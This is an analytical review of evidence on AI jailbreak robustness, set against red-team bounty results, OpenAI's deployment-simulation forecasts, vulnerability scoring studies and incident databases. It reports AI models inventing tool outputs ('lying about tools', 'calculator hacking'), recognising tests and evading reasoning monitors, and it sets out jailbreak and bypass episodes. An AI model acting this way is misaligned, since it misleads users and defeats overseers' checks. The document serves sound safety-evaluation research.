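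| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

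The newest system has the lowest rate, but that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one discovery. At the oldest system's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of either system in the middle rows, they would have found one or none nearly half the time. The evidence that the probe reduced the compute needed to run the system is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improved safety.

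When testing the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the marking schemes. These changes probably helped the attackers, in which case the table understates the improvement. But Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which could have discouraged people from reporting them.

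The result depended on who was attacking, which matters more than any of these adjustments. According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Real users, recruited attackers

The refusal rates in the table come from real users, and the rest of the data comes from recruited attackers. Anthropic has therefore measured how often its safeguard refuses requests in deployment, but how well the safeguard protects against jailbreaks there is still inferred from the red teaming.

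The discovery rate can't fill this gap by itself. To turn 0.005 per thousand into a number of successful attacks, one would need to know how many attack queries real users send and how closely they resemble the red-teamers' queries. Even then, the result would only count discoveries, and a jailbreak can be used many times after it is discovered. Finding one may take 30 hours and thousands of queries, but once somebody posts it online, others can use it without searching. A single discovery could lead to no harmful uses or to thousands, depending on who learns of it and how fast Anthropic responds.

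A successful jailbreak may also be less useful to an attacker than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions and measured 74% accuracy normally, but 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks. A model that inaccurate would be a poor guide for somebody who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. However, the difference between the two jailbreaks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

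### Counting the attacks that get through

A missed attack leaves a record that looks like any other permitted exchange. Suppose one exchange in a million is a successful attack. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 exchanges would have a 1% chance of seeing one. A program could check all million exchanges, but if it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack.

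Reviewers could review only the exchanges that the probe flagged and the second stage then allowed. That would be about 54,500 per million exchanges, making the search about 18 times smaller, but it would miss every attack that the probe did not flag.

Anthropic has a better tool in what it calls offline monitoring, which means running slower and more powerful classifiers over stored exchanges. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists estimating how often attacks breach the live classifiers among its purposes, within limits set by privacy and by how long the company keeps data. These monitors miss attacks too, but the bounty offers a way to correct for that. Anthropic knows which bounty attacks succeeded, and it uses them to test its monitors. It could therefore calculate

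estimated successful attacks = confirmed attacks the monitor found ÷ share of known successes the monitor catches

If the monitor caught 80 of 100 successful bounty attacks and found 40 confirmed attacks in live traffic, the estimated total in live traffic would be 50. This estimate is reliable only if real attackers use methods like those in the bounty. The monitor might also miss the same attacks as the live classifiers, especially if Anthropic trained both on similar examples, and the estimate would then be too low. Cunningham and colleagues publish no count of this kind.

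Bounty reports show that a weakness exists, but not how many people have used it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of the deployed classifiers. Participants must sign an agreement not to disclose their findings, even after Anthropic fixes them, so outsiders can't count the reported jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic also pays companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer.

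Such monitoring could check a prediction Anthropic made in May 2025, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would still allow 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic considers short periods of availability tolerable because it expects weapon makers to need help over weeks or months, but it acknowledges that someone might quickly get a usable plan and carry it out without further help.

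### How paid attackers differ from real ones

In some ways the red-teamers had an easier task than a criminal would. Anthropic selected many of them for their experience, told them how the prototype worked and gave them feedback on their answers. On the sixth question of the public challenge, successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of grading. A real attacker without expertise could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which would be slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge. In a live product it can ban accounts and retrain the classifiers. According to its safeguards report, building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying it may take days.

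Some of the red-teamers' success came from exploiting the way answers were graded. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly did this, for instance with very long answers that earned points but would be of little use to someone making a weapon.

But a real attacker may have much more time and a stronger motive. Anthropic calculates that a winner who earns $26,000 for 50 hours' work makes $520 an hour. Averaged over all the hours worked, however, the public challenge paid about $15 an hour ($55,000 for 3,700 hours), and the first bounty paid about $20. Skilled people with better-paid work may not have taken part, or may have stopped early. Anthropic notes that the bounty would lose its value if universal jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere.

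Participants also had a reason to stop improving an attack once it drew out half the detail an unguarded model would give, which was enough to pass. Real attackers would keep going if they needed the rest. They would also choose their own questions, which could matter a lot because in the first bounty over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

### A bypass reported days after release

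Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with strict safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Before the release, its staff, outside organisations and the US and British governments had attacked them for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within days the US government learned of a bypass and barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone.

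Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it exposed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that the severity was still in dispute, and that officials attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". A narrow bypass doesn't contradict a red-team result about universal ones, and Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible. The episode concerned cybersecurity, so it gives no direct evidence about the weapons classifiers, but it does show that a test that finds no universal jailbreak can settle little once a product is public.

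Even the number of known jailbreaks is disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch, but Anthropic says it was not a real jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier blocks the government's reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This result covers a known attack, but an adaptive attacker would change the technique.

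The refusal rate from the shadow deployment does not apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately has that model block many harmless requests to catch more harmful ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was at first enough to send a user to a weaker model. Anthropic also began requiring Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. Some customers dislike this, but it gives the company a month to look for attacks that its classifiers missed.

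## Forecasts of model behaviour checked after release

OpenAI had unreleased models write new replies in old ChatGPT conversations, used those replies to predict how often each model would misbehave, and measured the actual rates after release. No other study compares pre-release tests with real use so directly. Most of the users in those conversations were probably not trying to attack the model, so the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness.

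### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. They all worked at OpenAI. The steps are:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Discard the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
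3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have a grading model check every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

As in shadow deployment, no user sees the test replies, but here the conversations are old ones instead of live traffic.

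The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before they answer. It tracked 20 categories, of which 11 concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing the output of a tool.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the forecast then predicts how many replies the grader will flag, which may differ from the number that show the behaviour. Many of the tracked rates are only about 10 per 100,000 replies, so even rare false alarms could make up much of the count. The same false alarms would appear in both measurements, so the forecast could look accurate even if the rate was wrong.

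### What OpenAI fixed in advance

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were prospective. The team made the earlier ones in retrospect, when the outcomes already existed.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed their predictions and scoring rules with a public registry on 6 March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the model's release. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new predictions were still made without knowledge of the results.

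Even the first set of forecasts may have been made a day after the release. Williams and colleagues say it came before the release, but they also say their measurements began on 12 March, seven days after release, which implies a release date of 5 March. A one-day delay would hardly matter if nobody had seen any data.

The revision affected the results. The researchers had registered two main hypotheses: that simulation would beat the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, and that it would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's existing test prompts. The March predictions did not clearly support either (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13). The April predictions clearly beat the forecasts based on test prompts (p = 0.006) but not the assumption of no change. The team then found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made simulation look better than it was. With those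 corrected, the p-values were 0.66 and 0.047. Williams and colleagues say the second should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### How close the forecasts came

The researchers measure error as a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ measured rate) and (measured rate ÷ forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecast for unsafe replies about self-harm was typical. The simulation predicted 5.5 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the measured rate was 3.7, an error of a factor of 1.49. At these rates, ten million replies would include 370 unsafe ones instead of the predicted 550. If the forecast had been too low by the same factor, there would have been about 820.

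The table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

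In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic but presents it as a search. OpenAI's announcement describes errors in the tail as roughly ten times larger than the median, but the error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three forecast releases. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some categories are a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next.

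### Two simpler ways to forecast

Simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 in only 11 of the 20 categories. Based on the rates that Williams and colleagues publish, the median error of assuming no change was also a factor of about 1.5, and its worst error was a factor of about 5, on extremism.

Simulation did better where behaviour had changed. Its forecasts were closer than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. Developers most want to know about these cases, and the forecast was excellent for lying about tools, whose rate tripled. But the researchers could identify these categories only after release, and choosing them guarantees that the assumption of no change did badly. Before release, a developer can't tell whether a large predicted change will prove accurate, as it did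 for lying about tools, or wrong, as it did for calculator hacking.

The registered test did not use the ratio. It used a score based on how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast p, and K cases among N replies, the score is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

and lower is better. Under this rule, errors in common categories count for more. Missing the rate of invented facts by a factor of 2.5 cost simulation more than missing calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Without invented facts, simulation would have had the better average score; without lying about tools, it would have done much worse. A result that depends this heavily on single categories can't settle which method is better.

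The other method compared with simulation used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult requests taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The prompts cover nine of the content categories, and simulation was closer to the actual GPT-5.4 rate in six of them. The researchers converted test scores into predicted rates by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models, so some of the error may come from this conversion. For non-violent crime, the fitted line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. OpenAI did not design the prompts for forecasting and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

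Predicting only whether a rate will rise or fall avoids that conversion. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven of 13 (54%) for the test prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the result is nine of ten against seven of ten. The perfect scores are still a real weakness of the test prompts, because the rate of extremism in production rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. The gap between the two methods rests on a handful of cases from three releases, two of them analysed in retrospect.

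### Where the errors came from

To isolate the error caused by replaying conversations, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own. Because the users and the model were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay. Replay error accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect replay the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the replay error arose mainly because the model ran through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

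Changes in what users ask for mattered less, at least between these similar models. Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed between successive models. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the movement. A forecast that was accurate at release can therefore become wrong within a month, even without an attacker.

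The method also has to find problems that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. However, this is only one example, found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. They assume their search catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, so it could have missed a new problem affecting one reply in 100,000, which would occur about seven times.

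Checking forecasts is harder to keep up than making them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was using simulation to forecast how a new release would behave. The forecasts included a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. It says it will prioritise such checks in future.

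### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with a customer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already affected the results of some safety tests. In a jailbreak test, it would probably make the measured attack success rate too low.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about how it was overseen or graded.

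| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Simulation and the ordinary tests differed greatly, and this is the study's most convincing result. Crude signs, such as exam-style questions, often gave the tests away. Many of the real conversations that the model misclassified as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

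Models mentioned testing slightly less often in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and the simulation produced fewer such surprises.

Tools are a particular problem when testing coding agents, which may read files and run commands hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. With a basic imitation, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close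 to chance, once the imitator could consult the original task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to other services. For GPT-5.6, with a newer judge, the figure was 42%, so the simulation may need constant updating to stay realistic as models improve.

Awareness can also change from one model to the next. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, along with a greater ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The second finding could undermine the forecasts directly, because the grader reads the model's reasoning to detect most kinds of deception. If a model hid its intentions, the measured rates of deception before and after release would both be too low, and they might still agree.

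### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's conversations. WildChat, a public substitute, contains a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 with recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

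Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and 19 categories. About 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to detect that a problem's rate has doubled. Outsiders would usually have to grade without seeing the models' reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misconduct only from 3.6 to 4.0.

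The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. Two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. An outsider can't learn much about prompt injection against agents from data like this.

Outsiders could publish forecasts based on WildChat, but only the developer could check them. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, and for 11 of the models the order closely matched the results of Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. Neither ranking was compared with the other companies' production data, so both could contain the same mistakes.

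### Why attackers are harder to forecast

None of the 20 categories measures how often attacks succeed. Some, such as help with violent crime, include replies that a jailbreak may have produced, but the grader does not separate these from replies to ordinary requests that the model should have refused.

Counting attackers' messages together with all others can hide a serious failure. Suppose attackers who want help with violent crime send one in every 10,000 messages and succeed 5% of the time. They account for 0.5 of the 15.9 cases per 100,000 messages. If one of them finds a jailbreak that works half the time and the others adopt it, they account for 5 cases and the total rises to 20.4. The attackers' success rate increases tenfold, but the total increases by a factor of only 1.3, which is less than the median error of the forecasts.

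Replaying old conversations also reproduces old attacks. The attacker's last message responded to the previous model's refusals, and the simulation stops after one new reply, so the attacker cannot respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues found no real benefit from simulating more turns, but they tested this on general traffic. A model may do well in the replay because nobody has practised attacking it yet. Laboratory tests were misleading in the same way, because the fixed prompt injections failed against defences until someone adapted them.

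The measurement window ran only from one week to three weeks after release, and useful jailbreaks may take longer to spread. The researchers also excluded conversations with attached files, traffic from other companies' software, and temporary chats, all of which are likely places for attacks. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, a setting that a careful criminal would presumably turn off.

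Even with complete data, the method would miss rare attacks. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red teaming for such cases. The GPT-5.6 system card reports jailbreak and prompt-injection tests separately. The jailbreak test uses attackers who adapt over a conversation, but it leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in the product. The prompt-injection test uses known attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, scored 0.910 out of 1 on the harder set. OpenAI does not convert either result into a forecast for production that could be checked after release.

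### Registering a forecast of attack success

The same design could be adapted to forecast attacks. The developer would separately predict the number of attack attempts per 100,000 messages and the share that will succeed, so that readers don't mistake a fall in attempts for a stronger defence.

To find enough attempts, the developer would have to search some parts of the traffic more heavily than others and correct for it afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach, called stratified sampling, for rare failures. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of messages as suspicious. Reviewers read 10,000 flagged messages and find 100 attacks, then read 50,000 unflagged ones and find one. The estimated rate is

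0.02 × (100 ÷ 10,000) + 0.98 × (1 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 0.022%

or about 22 attacks per 100,000 messages. The single attack among the unflagged messages contributes about 2 of the 22, and that part could easily be several times larger or close to zero.

The developer could register a low and a high forecast for the success rate. The low one would come from replaying recent real attacks against the whole new product, with its safeguards switched on. The high one would come from an adaptive attacker with a stated budget, say 150 attempts per goal. If the laboratory tests are informative, the real rate should start near the low forecast and move towards the high one as people learn how the new model behaves. A rate above the high forecast would mean that the laboratory attacker was too weak. The forecasts should cover each week for perhaps three months.

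The forecast would also need a simple baseline, and the obvious choice is the attack success rate against the previous model at the same number of weeks after its release. Predicting no change worked well for GPT-5.4, and a resource-intensive attack simulation that can't beat that prediction would add little.

The number of attackers limits how small a forecast error the check can detect. If the forecast is a 5% success rate and the sample contains 400 independent attempts, about 20 should succeed, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 29. The developer could tell a true rate of 5% from 10%, but not from 6%. One person may send hundreds of versions of the same attack, so the 400 attempts should come from different accounts. Reviewers must also judge success without relying on the safeguards under test.

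Fixes made after release would make the forecasts harder to score. OpenAI continues automated red teaming after launch and fixes jailbreaks that people report, so a low attack success rate in week six might mean that the forecast was accurate or that a jailbreak was quickly fixed. The developer could record the date of every change to the safeguards and register a new forecast each time. It should also keep a working copy of the old simulation and grader, which would have allowed OpenAI to check its GPT-5.5 predictions.

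Publishing the details of a forecast immediately would show attackers which methods the developer expects to work. An outside body could keep the forecast sealed until the measurement period ends. If that body also chose which conversations to sample, readers would not have to rely on the developer's assurance that nobody had looked at the outcomes first.

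## Incident records and how well severity scores predict attacks

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it records what its models do in use. Few companies publish anything similar, so researchers who want to know whether laboratory scores predict attacks usually have to start from known attacks and work back to the scores. Software security researchers did this more than a decade ago with a score that resembles an attack success rate.

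### Exploited flaws and their severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a software flaw from 0 to 10, combining three ratings of how easily an attacker could reach and use the flaw with three ratings of the resulting damage. Like a robustness experiment, it describes what an attacker could do but not whether anyone will try. US federal guidance nevertheless told organisations to use the scores when deciding which flaws to fix first.

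In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013; revised journal version 2014), Allodi and Massacci tested that rule with a case-control study, the kind of study that linked smoking to lung cancer. They compared three lists of flaws with a list of flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use.

| List | What it contains | Flaws | Share that Symantec saw attackers use |
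|---|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | All publicly recorded flaws | 49,599 | 2.1% |
| Exploit-DB | Flaws with a published demonstration of how to exploit them | 8,122 | 4.1% |
| Exploit kits | Flaws used by attack tools on sale to criminals | 114 | 75.7% |

Each share leaves out flaws that also appear further down the table. Symantec's own list had 1,277 flaws.

These raw shares could mislead because Symantec may not notice attacks on old or rare software. Allodi and Massacci therefore drew random samples from the three lists so that the sampled flaws were technically similar to the exploited ones. They then checked how well the score separated exploited flaws from the rest.

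Fixing flaws solely because they had high severity scores reduced the risk of attack by only about 3%. Fixing flaws with a published demonstration reduced it somewhat more, and fixing flaws for which criminals were selling an exploit reduced it most, by up to 60%. Allodi and Massacci compare the benefit of fixing the flaws found in exploit kits to that of wearing a seat belt.

The result for exploit kits probably slightly overstates how well they predict attacks. A kit sold to many criminals produces many similar attacks, which a company like Symantec can easily detect. Symantec's list does not cover a skilled attacker who targets a single firm. Kit makers may also copy exploits already in use, in which case the kit follows the attacks instead of predicting them.

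### Reading an odds ratio

Case-control studies usually report an odds ratio. In an invented example, a researcher takes 200 exploited flaws and 200 similar flaws that nobody exploited, then looks up the severity scores of all 400.

| Invented numbers | Exploited | Not exploited |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 120 | 100 |
| Lower score | 80 | 100 |

odds ratio = (120 × 100) ÷ (80 × 100) = 1.5

The researcher chose equal numbers of exploited and unexploited flaws, so the table cannot show how often attackers exploit a flaw with a high score. The odds ratio does not depend on that choice. With 2,000 unexploited flaws instead of 200, both numbers in the right-hand column would be about ten times larger, and the ratio would still be about 1.5. When exploitation is rare, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the two risks.

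Suppose 40 of the exploited flaws and two of the others appeared in an exploit kit. The odds ratio for kits would be (40 × 198) ÷ (160 × 2), or about 25.

To turn an odds ratio into a risk, we need the overall rate of exploitation. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share is stable, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). At that rate, attackers in the invented example would exploit 1.7% of high-scoring flaws, 1.1% of lower-scoring ones, and 22% of those in kits. If someone fixed every high-scoring flaw, more than 98% of the fixes would be for flaws that attackers don't exploit.

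Before any matching, 48% of the exploited flaws in Allodi and Massacci's published data scored 9 or more, compared with about 13% of the others. The same calculation on these real counts gives an odds ratio of about 6. This strong association seems to contradict the finding that the score is nearly useless.

Part of the explanation is that exploitation is rare. Even among flaws scoring 9 or more, Symantec saw attackers use fewer than 9%. Matching probably explains some of the rest, because attackers prefer certain popular programs, and flaws in those programs may also tend to score high. But the matching may also hide part of the score's real value, because some of the characteristics Allodi and Massacci matched on came from the six ratings that make up the score. Matching on all six would give both groups identical scores and guarantee a null result. The safest conclusion is that a high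 score helps predict which flaws attackers choose, but far too weakly to justify deciding which flaws to fix by score alone.

A severity score can also come too late to predict an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that 23% of the exploited flaws VulnCheck catalogued in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published. The median time from publication to inclusion in the catalogue was 80 days, so the 1.4% will probably rise for flaws recorded late in the year.

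Official advice has moved toward Allodi and Massacci's findings. Clubic reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines in June 2026. CISA now wants organisations to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and with machines exposed to the internet, instead of relying on the CVSS score alone.

### What AI incident databases record

To repeat this test for adversarial robustness, researchers would need a list of attacked AI systems, a comparison group of similar systems, and a laboratory score for each system. The list is the easiest of these to find, but the available lists are poor.

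*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, updated to July 2026) compares nine incident databases and collections. The largest, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database has more than 1,500. Most entries don't involve attackers. The collections that focus on real attacks are much smaller. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 31 case studies in its ATLAS collection, and an academic team gathered 32 anonymous reports. Most databases rely on media reports rather than information from the organisations involved.

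The records also lack detail. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that entries in the AI Incident Database nearly always give a title, a date and the organisation that ran the system. Fields for the attacker's intent and how the system failed are optional and are blank in most entries. Even the size of a database can be unclear. Krawczyk and colleagues could see 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on the website of AVID, the database that includes the Proofpoint case, while Bieringer and colleagues say it has more than 1,500 entries.

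Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting attacks, and the European standards body ETSI has chosen it as the basis for a standard. The form separates vulnerabilities from incidents, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. Each report includes the exact version of the model, the defences in place, the attacker's access and intent, and the harm. The model version would be especially useful because researchers could use it to look up laboratory test results.

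Three of the researchers each used the form to label the same five incidents. They measured agreement between two people as the number of labels both chose divided by the number that either chose. The average was 0.71, which they call good, but five incidents is a very small test. They disagreed most about harm, which is the information a study of damage would need. Agreement between ChatGPT's labels and the human ones was only about 0.55. Some of the experts consulted found the form bureaucratic and said it asked for information that a company might not know or want to share.

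Under their definition, an AI security incident must affect the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and cause harm, such as injury or damage to property. This definition suits a database of incidents, but it leaves out every attack that a defence stopped. A researcher using such records could not tell a system that resisted 1,000 attacks from one that nobody attacked.

Flaws in the software around AI models have better records. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google tracked more than 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, about half of them in frameworks for coordinating agents. Google confirmed attacks on only a handful, whereas the general exploitation rate of 1.4% would predict about 21. Attackers may have little interest in these tools so far, or many of the flaws may be new, with few people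 watching for attacks on them. These are weaknesses in program code, so they are weak evidence of how well a model resists prompt injection.

### What companies ask outsiders to report

A company's disclosure rules affect which weaknesses people report to it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting a weakness and only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses.

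The policies that mentioned AI varied by type of attack. Of the companies that named prompt injection, ten accepted reports and four refused them. For adversarial examples, four accepted reports and one refused them. For jailbreaks, three accepted reports and eight refused them. Google's stated reasons for refusing jailbreak reports include that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Any record built from these channels will contain few reports of jailbreaks, however common jailbreaks are.

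Piao and colleagues also linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these entries, and failures and limitations of the systems another 25%. Model theft and adversarial examples, which take up much of the research literature, accounted for less than 10%.

OpenAI received about a fifth of all company mentions. ChatGPT's popularity and press coverage are at least as plausible an explanation as weaker products. Nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how many people use each product. Piao and colleagues warn that the database favours newsworthy incidents, and that technical attacks may go unreported because the company quietly fixes the weakness or never notices the attacker.

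### Do most organisations need robust models?

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations should leave their models as they are and rely on cheaper protections around them, partly because few attacks have been recorded. Training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

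They express the trade-off as a comparison of expected costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and, in their equation, that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If training costs nothing extra, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

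acceptable loss = (r × p × A) ÷ (1 − p + r × p)

When attacks and ordinary errors do equal harm, a robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at most p × A below the ordinary model's, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Few robust models lose so little accuracy.

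The acceptable loss of accuracy is sensitive to the assumed harm and frequency of attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points, and many robust models would qualify. If attacks are also ten times rarer, it falls back to 0.94. The model's assumptions favour robust training, so the case against robust training depends mainly on p, the probability of an attack, being small. Raff and colleagues chose their values of p by judgement, after looking for documented attacks.

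Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. Only one was clearly a successful crime: fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition and took $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues point out that fingerprints or in-person registration would have helped more than a robust model. Most of the other cases were demonstrations by researchers. Raff's team considers the risk low in the Proofpoint case because the attack on the copied model left other parts of the spam filter untouched.

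This selection excludes attacks that relied only on human effort. That makes sense in a paper about machine-computed attacks, but the phishing evidence suggests that most criminals evade these systems through human effort. The eight cases are therefore better evidence that computed attacks are rare than that attacks on models are rare.

The absence of recorded attacks is also weak evidence that few occurred. An attack appears in a database only if somebody notices it, traces it to the model, makes it public and enters it. Suppose that victims notice 20% of successful attacks, trace 25% of those to the model and publish 10% of the traced cases, and that 50% of the published cases reach a database. Then 1,000 successful attacks would leave two or three entries. A researcher who found three entries could not tell whether 1,000 attacks had succeeded or only three had taken place and all were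 reported.

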